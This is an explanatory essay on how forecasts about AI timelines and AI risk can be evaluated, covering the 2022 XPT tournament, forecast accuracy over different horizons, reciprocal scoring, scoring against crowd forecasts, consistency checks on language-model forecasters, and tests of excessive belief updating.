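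*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* found significantly more agreement in the 2022 tournament about nearer-term AI outcomes than about AI risk, although AI experts gave somewhat earlier dates for some capabilities. If the answer to a question surprises one side, it can still change people's views more than the expected change suggests. Several answers together could also change views more than one would, but the institute did not ask how the questions were correlated, so nobody can calculate their combined effect.

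The two groups mostly disagreed about what would happen after AI became very capable. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant areas, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Progress in many AI capabilities did not seem to be a strong crux for either side. A rater who used benchmark results to choose between the two groups' estimates for 2100 would rely on evidence that neither group considers very relevant.

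The project lets participants record how they link near-term questions to long-term ones by stating in advance what they would believe after each possible answer. In one of the institute's illustrations, a concerned participant puts the question about 2100 at 25% and gives a near-term crux a 20% chance. Her 25% would fall to 6.2% if the crux happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. Once the crux is resolved, a rater can check whether she changes her estimate as she said she would, even if the question about 2100 isn't resolved in her lifetime.

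### Does accuracy fall with distance?

Checking whether forecasts get less accurate over longer ranges might show how near-term skill carries over. The forum writer niplav did this in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, using about 45,000 forecasts from each of the sites Metaculus and PredictionBook, made between one day and ten years before the outcome.

Across all forecasts, accuracy hardly depended on how far ahead the forecast was made. The correlation between a forecast's Brier score and the time left until the outcome was 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook. A positive correlation means that longer-range forecasts were worse. When niplav compared whole questions, the correlations were −0.01 and −0.05, so if anything, questions that ran longer received slightly better forecasts. But among forecasts of the same question, the later ones were generally more accurate.

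Short-term and long-term forecasts can differ in accuracy because the questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a site's one-month questions are about close elections, where a well-calibrated forecaster says 50%, and its five-year questions are about unlikely upheavals, where she says 5%. Her expected Brier score is 0.25 on the elections and 0.0475 on the upheavals. Lower scores are better, so her five-year forecasts look more accurate, even though she may know nothing beyond the base rate in either case. Comparing forecasts of the same question made at different times removes this problem. Comparing each score with a simple baseline's score on the same question also helps.

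As niplav notes, Dillon also found that forecasts with longer horizons were more accurate, and this was probably not because more experienced forecasters made them.

Estimates of how far ahead forecasts become no better than chance are not usable yet. Using all the forecasts from PredictionBook, niplav got 18 years with one type of curve and 75 days with another. For Metaculus, the two estimates were 3.6 years and one day.

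In a review published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts in the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament about two years ahead were significantly worse than those under a year. This is mildly encouraging for two-year forecasts but provides little evidence about twenty-year ones.

People may also have different incentives when they answer distant questions. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) reports strong evidence that a preference for earlier rewards affects real forecasts. For example, suppose someone thinks an event is equally likely to happen next year or in ten years, and a reward in ten years is worth 60% as much to her as one next year. If she is rewarded by a log score when the event happens, her best answer is to give next year a probability of 1/1.6, or 62.5%, instead of 50%.

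The distortion should grow the further ahead people forecast, so someone whose near-term forecasts are honest could still give dates that are too early for distant events. The study's data come mainly from short-term forecasts because most long-term forecasts on Metaculus have no outcome yet.

### Two readings of the same misses

People who think AI is moving faster than cautious forecasters realise can point to a repeated error. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. By the second year the machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low, as they were in the 2022 tournament. The two failures aren't independent, because both exercises included MATH and their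 periods overlap, but failing to adjust is more worrying than a single miss. If the same forces drive progress on benchmarks and general AI, forecasters who underestimated benchmark progress are probably underestimating progress towards general AI too.

The other reading is that benchmarks are a poor guide to when HLMI will arrive. Epoch AI notes that people can expect HLMI late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because they give the scores less weight. It calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that general AI is decades away. RE-Bench, for instance, tests machine learning research with tidy, separate problems and quick feedback, while real research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. On this view, a forecaster who was wrong about RE-Bench may still be right about AI in 2050.

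How much a forecaster should revise her long-term forecast depends on which of the two readings is correct. Suppose that in 2022 she gave a 20% chance to a fast path for AI and 80% to a slow one. She thought Olympiad gold by 2025 had a 30% chance on the fast path and 5% on the slow one, or 10% overall. Once an AI wins gold by then, the chance of the fast path rises to 60%. If she gives general AI by 2040 a 70% chance on the fast path and 20% on the slow one, her forecast for it should rise from 30% to 50%. If the two paths differ only in test scores, and general AI by 2040 has a 30% chance on either, her forecast should stay at 30%.

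The first reading is more convincing for milestones that resemble the tests, such as solving harder mathematics or longer programming problems. A rater has good reason to expect cautious forecasts of these milestones to be too late. Some shift toward earlier dates still seems right for general AI, because it would be surprising if rapid progress on such a wide range of tests had no bearing on it. The revenue figures also suggest that more than test scores is improving, though people can pay for a tool that is far from replacing them. The case for a large revision to the risk of catastrophe by 2100 is weak, because that risk also depends on the goals of AI systems and how society responds.

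The rater should also check whether the forecaster has already made the revision. The tournament's probabilities date from 2022. If a superforecaster has since moved her date for general AI earlier because of the Olympiad, a rater who moves it again for the same reason counts the evidence twice.

### What the 2030 questions could settle

The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. For the first time, raters will be able to compare the same people's accuracy over about three years and about eight. This will give direct evidence about r, the chance that whoever is right about the near question is also right about the far one. But a correlation between the two could also come from luck. If AI keeps progressing quickly until 2030, people who gave high forecasts in 2022 will do well both times, even if they only made one lucky guess about its pace.

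Some of the questions could help separate the two readings because they measure AI's effects outside benchmarks. They cover labour force participation in rich countries, US spending on computer research and development, and the share of US output from software and information services. If AI passes nearly every test by 2030 and these measures barely change, that would support the view that the benchmarks were a poor guide. Large changes would support the first reading, although a recession or a new way of measuring output could also change these figures.

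The question of whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists could provide stronger evidence, but only if the answer is "yes". The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%, so a "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to 1.

Most of the questions from the 2023 project also resolve in 2030. If nobody has found the kind of dangerous capabilities described in the METR question by then, the concerned group expects to be less worried, because years of progress will have passed without them. The sceptics, who gave little weight to theoretical arguments, said that real demonstrations of such capabilities would change their views. The institute leaves open how much being mostly right about 2030 should increase trust in a group's estimate for 2100.

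## Scoring forecasts without any outcome

Nobody will know whose estimates for 2100 were right even after the 2030 questions have resolved, so a rater who wants to score those estimates now must do it without an outcome. She can compare a forecast with other people's forecasts or look for faults in the forecaster's own answers. Both methods give a score quickly, but a forecaster can score perfectly on either and still be wrong.

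### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring replaces the outcome with the median forecast of another skilled group. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe the method, which has four steps:

1. Recruit people with strong forecasting records.
2. Split them into two teams that cannot communicate with each other.
3. Ask everyone to predict the other team's median forecast.
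4. Pay each person according to the squared distance between her answer and that median, with more money for a smaller distance.

If the other team's median is 30%, a forecaster who said 20% scores 0.01 and one who said 35% scores 0.0025. The organisers can calculate these scores on the day forecasting closes, even for a question about 2100.

The score does not depend on the truth, so the method works only if looking for the truth is the best way to predict the other team's answer. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* that if all the teams expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer becomes the stable Schelling point, the answer people converge on without talking to each other.

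Karger and colleagues use a small example to explain when this fails. Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. If they all answer 0, none of them can gain by changing their answer, so making no effort is as stable as doing the serious modelling. But if Anna always does the work, the other two know that someone does, and everyone believes that careful research leads to the same answer, then 500 million is the only stable outcome. The last assumption is strong for AI risk, where careful people have reached very different answers.

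Forecasters also have a reason to ignore evidence that only they have. Suppose published studies suggest 100 million deaths, and each forecaster's own research is as reliable as all those studies together. Anna's research suggests 200 million, so she believes 150 million. She expects the others' research to suggest 150 million on average, which they would combine with the published figure to get 125 million. Her best answer is therefore 125 million if they report what they believe, but 112.5 million if they reason as she does. Each further round of this reasoning halves the distance to 100 million, so people who care only about the prize end up repeating the published figure.

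The formal model in *Reciprocal Scoring* avoids this result by assuming that forecasters start with no shared information. In practice, Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that pool what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it, so someone who has read it should use it in their forecast. This works for facts that anyone could find, but it helps less when a forecaster's advantage is better judgment about facts that everyone has.

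### Two experiments

In the first experiment, in June 2021, 1,284 people from an online survey site forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid cases, the oil price and the temperature in New York. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned them to three groups. They offered one group prizes for accuracy and another prizes for matching a panel of 17 superforecasters, and told the third that a random draw would decide its prizes. The table gives each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the third group's average, so lower is better.

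| Group | People | Error of best guesses | Error over five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The people who tried to match the panel made best guesses about as accurate as those of the people who tried to match reality (p = 0.40), and clearly better than those of the people with random prizes (p = 0.001). They did slightly worse than the people who tried to match reality over all five percentiles (p = 0.03), but that measure is not a proper scoring rule. It adds up the squared distance from each percentile to the result, so a forecaster does best by giving the same number five times instead of an honest range. The typical ranges of the people who tried to match reality were narrower on eight of the ten questions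 and equally wide on the other two, which gives them an advantage on this measure even if their forecasts were no better.

The experiment was a much easier test than a question about 2100. The outcomes were less than four weeks away. The superforecasters on the panel were also competing for accuracy prizes themselves, which gave them a reason to look for the truth whatever anyone else forecast. Prizes don't give either team that reason when two teams only predict each other.

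In the second experiment, in the summer of 2020, two teams did predict each other. Each had about a dozen forecasters with excellent records. They estimated US Covid deaths as things stood, then under each of 11 policies, such as closing schools, and under two combinations of policies. The teams largely agreed on which policies would save the most lives in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

Both teams also forecast far too few deaths. Their combined median was 280,000 US deaths for 2020, when the country reported almost 379,000, and about 110,000 for 2021, when it had recorded nearly 317,000 by the end of September. If the other team's median for 2020 was also 280,000, a forecaster who correctly said 379,000 would have missed that median by 99,000 and earned less than a teammate who said 280,000.

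Nobody can check the estimated policy effects in the same way, because most of the policies never happened as described. Karger and colleagues instead compared the estimates with later research and got mixed results. Later studies found that bans on large gatherings did relatively little, as the teams had estimated, but they found weak evidence that stay-at-home orders worked, which the teams had ranked as the most effective single policy.

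The incentives may have changed some answers too. Of 19 participants who completed an anonymous survey afterward, seven said they had sometimes given answers that differed from their exact beliefs, by about 15% on average.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

The main objection to reciprocal scoring, which the Covid forecasts illustrate, is that a forecaster scores better by sharing the panel's error than by avoiding it. Karger and colleagues reply that a panel with a strong record is unlikely to be badly biased. But superforecasters had excellent records and still underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, so someone who foresaw that progress would have scored poorly against a panel of them.

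A more modest reply is to use reciprocal scores only alongside real outcomes. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call reciprocal scores a "silver standard" and accuracy the gold standard. They would trust reciprocal scores only where these demonstrably reduce noise or bias, or help predict observable outcomes. They also accept that two teams may agree because they share misconceptions.

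Their plan includes what they call *shadowing*. Whenever organisers ask a question that will not resolve for years, they also ask each team to predict the other team's median answer. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which began three months after they published the plan, used reciprocal scoring for its estimates of risks by 2100.

The method is harder to apply when the two groups are known to disagree, as superforecasters and specialists did about AI in that tournament. In the 2023 project on AI risk, the final medians were 0.12% among sceptics and 20% among concerned participants. Suppose a participant believes the risk is 5%. She should answer 0.12% if organisers score her against the sceptics and 20% if they score her against the concerned group. Her answers show that she understands both sides, but neither reveals her own estimate. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock say that the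 logic of the method breaks down if teams can guess each other's views without studying the question. Once organisers publish a group's median, anyone scored against that group again can look it up.

### Scoring against the crowd's current forecast

Forecasting sites already publish crowd forecasts for thousands of open questions, so a rater can use those without recruiting a second team. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this to score language models. It issues 1,000 questions every two weeks, some from Metaculus, Manifold and Polymarket. While a question from one of these sites is open, a model's score is (f − c)², where f is the model's forecast and c is the previous day's crowd forecast. When the question resolves, the ordinary Brier score replaces this interim score. Karger and colleagues consider the interim score a good estimate because crowd forecasts tend to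 approach the truth as the resolution date gets closer.

Scoring each model by (f − c)², the squared difference between its forecast f and the crowd's forecast c, ranks models correctly on average if the crowd is unbiased. For example, events that an unbiased crowd gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, whatever the models forecast. With an unbiased crowd, a model's expected Brier score is (f − c)² + c(1 − c), as with a fractional resolution at c. The second term is the same for every model, so leaving it out does not change the ranking.

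If the crowd is biased, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose the crowd says 15%, and two models say 15% and 30%.

| Forecast | Score against the crowd | Expected Brier score, true chance 15% | Expected Brier score, true chance 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0 | 0.128 | 0.233 |
| 30% | 0.023 | 0.150 | 0.210 |

The first model scores better against the crowd's forecast in either case, but if the true chance is 30%, it is the worse forecaster. In general, scoring against the crowd identifies the better model when the crowd's forecast and the true chance are on the same side of the midpoint between the two models' forecasts, which is 22.5% here. A biased crowd can therefore still rank two models correctly, but nobody can rely on this without knowing the size of the bias.

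Random errors in the crowd's forecast do less harm, because they add the same expected amount to every independent forecaster's score. Copying is a bigger problem. Suppose the crowd says 10% when models submit their forecasts and 12% a month later. A model that copied the crowd scores 0.0004, and one that answered 30% scores 0.0324. If the event then happens, their scores become 0.81 and 0.49. Karger and colleagues fill in any missing answer to these questions with the crowd's forecast, so that nobody gains an advantage just by collecting the crowd's numbers from the websites. This treats models equally, but it also lets a model get a nearly perfect provisional score by leaving a question blank.

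Provisional scores look better than final ones because they omit c(1 − c), where c is the crowd's probability. If the crowd gives an event a 12% chance and that probability is correct, resolving the question adds an average of 0.106 to everyone's score. A rater should therefore compare models only on the same questions and at the same date.

A crowd forecast on a question about AI in 2040 may barely move for years, and until it does, scoring against it mainly measures agreement with the crowd. A forecaster who is right for reasons the crowd has not yet accepted will score poorly until the crowd accepts them.

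A *self-resolving market* pays traders according to its own later price, without using an outcome. In one design, trading stops at a random moment, and the last price determines what earlier traders receive. A trader who expects later traders to see her evidence and add their own should trade on what she believes, since that is her best guess of the final price. But if she expects them to follow a popular view regardless of the evidence, she should follow it too. The random ending makes it harder to push the price at the last minute, but it doesn't stop traders from all making the same error.

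*Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a worldwide system of forecasts up to 2050 that includes peer prediction and scoring against market prices. The system would label such scores provisional and keep them separate from the scores of forecasts checked against facts. Nobody has tested the proposal yet.

### Contradictions between a forecaster's own answers

A rater can also find some errors without consulting anyone else. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance of happening by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035, at least one of those numbers is wrong, because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2035.

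Other contradictions involve several events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI will automate coding by 2030, and a 50% chance that, if it does, unemployment will double by 2032. To be consistent, she must give a 20% chance that both will happen. If she says 30%, her answers conflict, though the rater can't tell which one to change.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten such rules to language models. They measured the size of each contradiction by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. If a model gives p to an event and n to its not happening, the guaranteed profit is

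−2 ln(√(p(1 − n)) + √((1 − p)n)),

which is zero when p + n = 1. For answers of 50% and 60%, it is about 0.01, and Paleka and colleagues counted anything larger as a failure. For 89% and 1%, which also miss 100% by ten points, it is 0.057. The same ten points matter more there because a probability near zero is a much stronger claim.

They then tested whether models with fewer contradictions were also more accurate, using 242 questions from Manifold and Metaculus and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All the questions resolved between May and August 2024. The table shows the correlation between models' contradictions and their Brier scores. A high positive number means that more consistent models tended to be more accurate.

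| Rule | Forecasting sites | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| If A implies B, P(A) is no higher than P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A) is the weighted average of P(A if B) and P(A if not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The fourth rule, which covers the 2030 and 2035 example, was only a weak guide to accuracy. The rules that multiply conditional probabilities were much better guides, probably because they are harder to satisfy without thinking. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten rules, including the last three single rules in the table. She fails the first two because 50% times 50% is 25%, not the 50% she answered.

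These correlations are less impressive than they look. Paleka and colleagues tested a limited set of models, and with only a dozen, for instance, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% range from about −0.1 to 0.8. Better models also tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on college-level MMLU questions, which don't involve forecasting, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38. The combined consistency score did only slightly better, at 0.62 and 0.49, although an alternative measure of the contradictions reached 0.85 and 0.66.

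Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusted the answers until they agreed. Its forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other rules, and they did not reliably become more accurate. If people start to reward consistency, it may stop being a sign of good forecasting, because a person can remove every contradiction from her dates for general AI without learning anything about AI.

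Contradictions are still useful for finding answers that need more thought, and they are common. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the third rule on 58% of the pairs from forecasting sites. AI researchers as a group broke the fourth rule when they expected machines to do all tasks decades before machines could do all occupations.

The test covered only questions that resolved within months. Paleka and colleagues have also published 3,000 checks built from questions that resolve by 2028. These should give the first good evidence of whether consistency predicts accuracy several years ahead.

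### Changing one's mind too much

Forecasters who update their probabilities leave a record of how they change their minds. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use such records to test whether the changes are rational, without knowing what news caused them. They compare two quantities:

- *movement*, the sum of the squared changes in the probability;
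- *uncertainty*, p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%.

For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Suppose she gives a probability of p today and will give p′ tomorrow. As with the cruxes about AI risk, p must equal the average of the possible values of p′. Her expected movement, measured as the squared change, is therefore the average of p′² minus p². Her expected fall in uncertainty is p(1 − p) minus the average of p′(1 − p′), which simplifies to the same amount.

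Two coin tosses give a simple check. The chance of two heads starts at 25%, so uncertainty starts at 0.1875 and must fall to zero by the second toss. If the first toss is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to 0%, for a movement of 0.0625. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty.

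Now suppose a forecaster's probability that AI will reach some milestone by 2030 goes from 20% to 50%, then to 30% and 40%.

| Forecast | Squared change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | – | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 40% | 0.01 | 0.24 |

Her total movement is 0.14 and her uncertainty has risen by 0.08, so her excess movement is 0.14 + 0.08 = 0.22. She seems to keep changing her mind without learning anything.

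One path like this doesn't prove that the forecaster updated irrationally, because the two quantities are equal only on average over everything that might have happened. With the coins, a rational observer moves too much by this measure half the time and too little the other half. The forecaster may have seen an impressive new model, then a discouraging evaluation of it, and responded correctly to both.

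A single forecast path has to be extreme to count as evidence. A rational forecaster who starts at 20% has an expected total movement of 0.16 by the time the question resolves. Since movement can't be negative, she has at most a 5% chance of reaching 0.16/0.05 = 3.2. Reaching 3.2 would take about 36 moves between 20% and 50%. The test is therefore mainly useful when applied to many questions at once.

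Augenblick and Rabin applied this test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014. On average, movement was 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others, which suggests a lasting habit. Overreacting to news or forgetting earlier evidence produces too much movement, while underreacting to news produces too little. For sports events on the betting exchange Betfair, movement and the fall in uncertainty were nearly equal after Augenblick and Rabin removed very rapid price changes.

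In *How Much Can I Make*, a study of Americans' wage expectations, Brown and Chan (2025) found a much larger excess, with average movement at 518% of the average fall in uncertainty. Their simulations suggest that measurement error is unlikely to be the only cause, but it is a serious concern in any such test. Suppose each of a forecaster's answers includes a random error with a standard deviation of three percentage points. Each update then adds 2 × 0.03² = 0.0018 to her expected movement. Over 100 updates, the errors add 0.18, which is more than the 0.16 she should move in total from a start of 20%.

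The test also can't identify a good forecaster, because someone who says 50% on the first day and never updates has no excess movement, however much evidence she ignores.

### What the changes in Metaculus' AGI dates show

Metaculus' forecasts of when general AI will arrive seem well suited to this test. Between 2025 and 2026, the estimated dates on its two questions moved later, and one then moved earlier again. This could be a sign that the forecasters were overreacting to news.

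But the test applies to probabilities, and these forecasts are dates. Augenblick and Rabin show that a forecaster can rationally move an expected value back and forth by any amount, because a large change may be small compared with her uncertainty. To test her, a rater would also need to know the variance of her forecast at each point in time.

Median dates can mislead a rater even more. Suppose a forecaster gives general AI a 51% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, almost no chance in the following decade, and a 49% chance of coming later or never. Her median date is 2030 or earlier. If she lowers the 51% to 49%, her median moves at least ten years later, but her movement on the question "by the end of 2030?" is only 0.0004.

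Median arrival dates also move later when nothing happens. Suppose a forecaster thinks general AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year. Her median is always about 6.6 years away, so it moves one year later for each year without general AI, and she can predict this in advance. But she should expect no change, on average, in her probability that general AI arrives by a fixed deadline. With four years to go, that probability is 34.4%. After a year, it will be 100% if general AI has arrived and 27.1% if it has not, and the average of those, weighted by their chances (10% and 90%), is still 34.4%.

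Part of any shift to later dates could come from the passing of time alone. A shift to earlier dates needs another explanation, such as news about AI, a change of opinion or a change in who is forecasting. Metaculus' estimates combine many people's answers, so the median can move when people join or stop updating, even if no individual changes their mind.

A better test would use the crowd's full distribution on the first day of each month. The rater would read off the probability of general AI by a fixed date, such as the start of 2030, add up the squared monthly changes, and repeat this for many AI questions that don't all respond to the same news. The reversal in the dates doesn't by itself show that Metaculus forecasters were irrational or wrong.

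It is also hard to check forecasts on the two questions against each other, because their criteria don't guarantee that "weakly general" AI will come no later than general AI. A system could meet all the conditions of the harder question and still fail the easier one, for example because its training data included too many SAT exams.

### Paying people to think about the distant future

Organisers could instead promise to pay forecasters once the outcome is known, but a distant payment is a weak reason to work hard today. Suppose a prize paid in 2050 is worth $100 × (1 − Brier score), and ten hours of research would lower a forecaster's expected Brier score by 0.02. The research would raise her expected prize by $2. If she could earn 5% a year elsewhere, that $2 is worth 62 cents in 2026, or about 6 cents per hour of research. A 30% chance that the organisers will disappear before 2050 reduces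 the 62 cents to 43.

She would also learn nothing from the result until 2050, so she could not use it to improve her next forecast.

The problem is worse if the event itself would reduce the value of the payment, as human extinction or sudden wealth for everyone would. This weakens the forecaster's incentive to do research and also changes her best answer. If she believes the event has probability q, and the payment would keep only a fraction w of its value if the event happened, her best answer under the Brier score is

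qw/(qw + 1 − q).

The Brier score is proper only if the money a forecaster is paid is worth the same to her whatever happens. Suppose she believes an event has a 20% chance of happening. If the event would halve the value of the payment, she maximizes its expected value to her by reporting 11%. If the event would make the payment worthless, she does so by reporting 0%.

The chance of dying before being paid can weaken the incentive to bet less than the incentive to do research for a prize. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that everyone will die next year, and can stake $50 now to receive $70 in two years if she is alive. The bet can still be worth taking, even though the expected payment is only $35. If she would otherwise have left the $50 in the bank, she loses nothing she would have used if everyone dies, and gains $20 if they don't. Time spent on research is different, because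 she could have enjoyed that time before the disaster.

Long delays can also leave market prices wrong. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening by 2050, but its market price is 5%. A trader can buy a "no" share for 95 cents and will almost certainly receive a dollar in 2050. She earns only about 0.2% a year, so she has little reason to correct the price unless the market pays interest on her money. A rater who uses the price to score other forecasts would then favour people who say 5% over those who correctly say 1%.

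One of the main attractions of reciprocal scoring is that it avoids the long wait for outcomes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock expect people to take more care when they will get a score within days than when they must wait 10 or 20 years, so they predict that the accuracy of reciprocal forecasts will fall more slowly as questions become more distant. Nobody can test this prediction for distant questions until those questions resolve.
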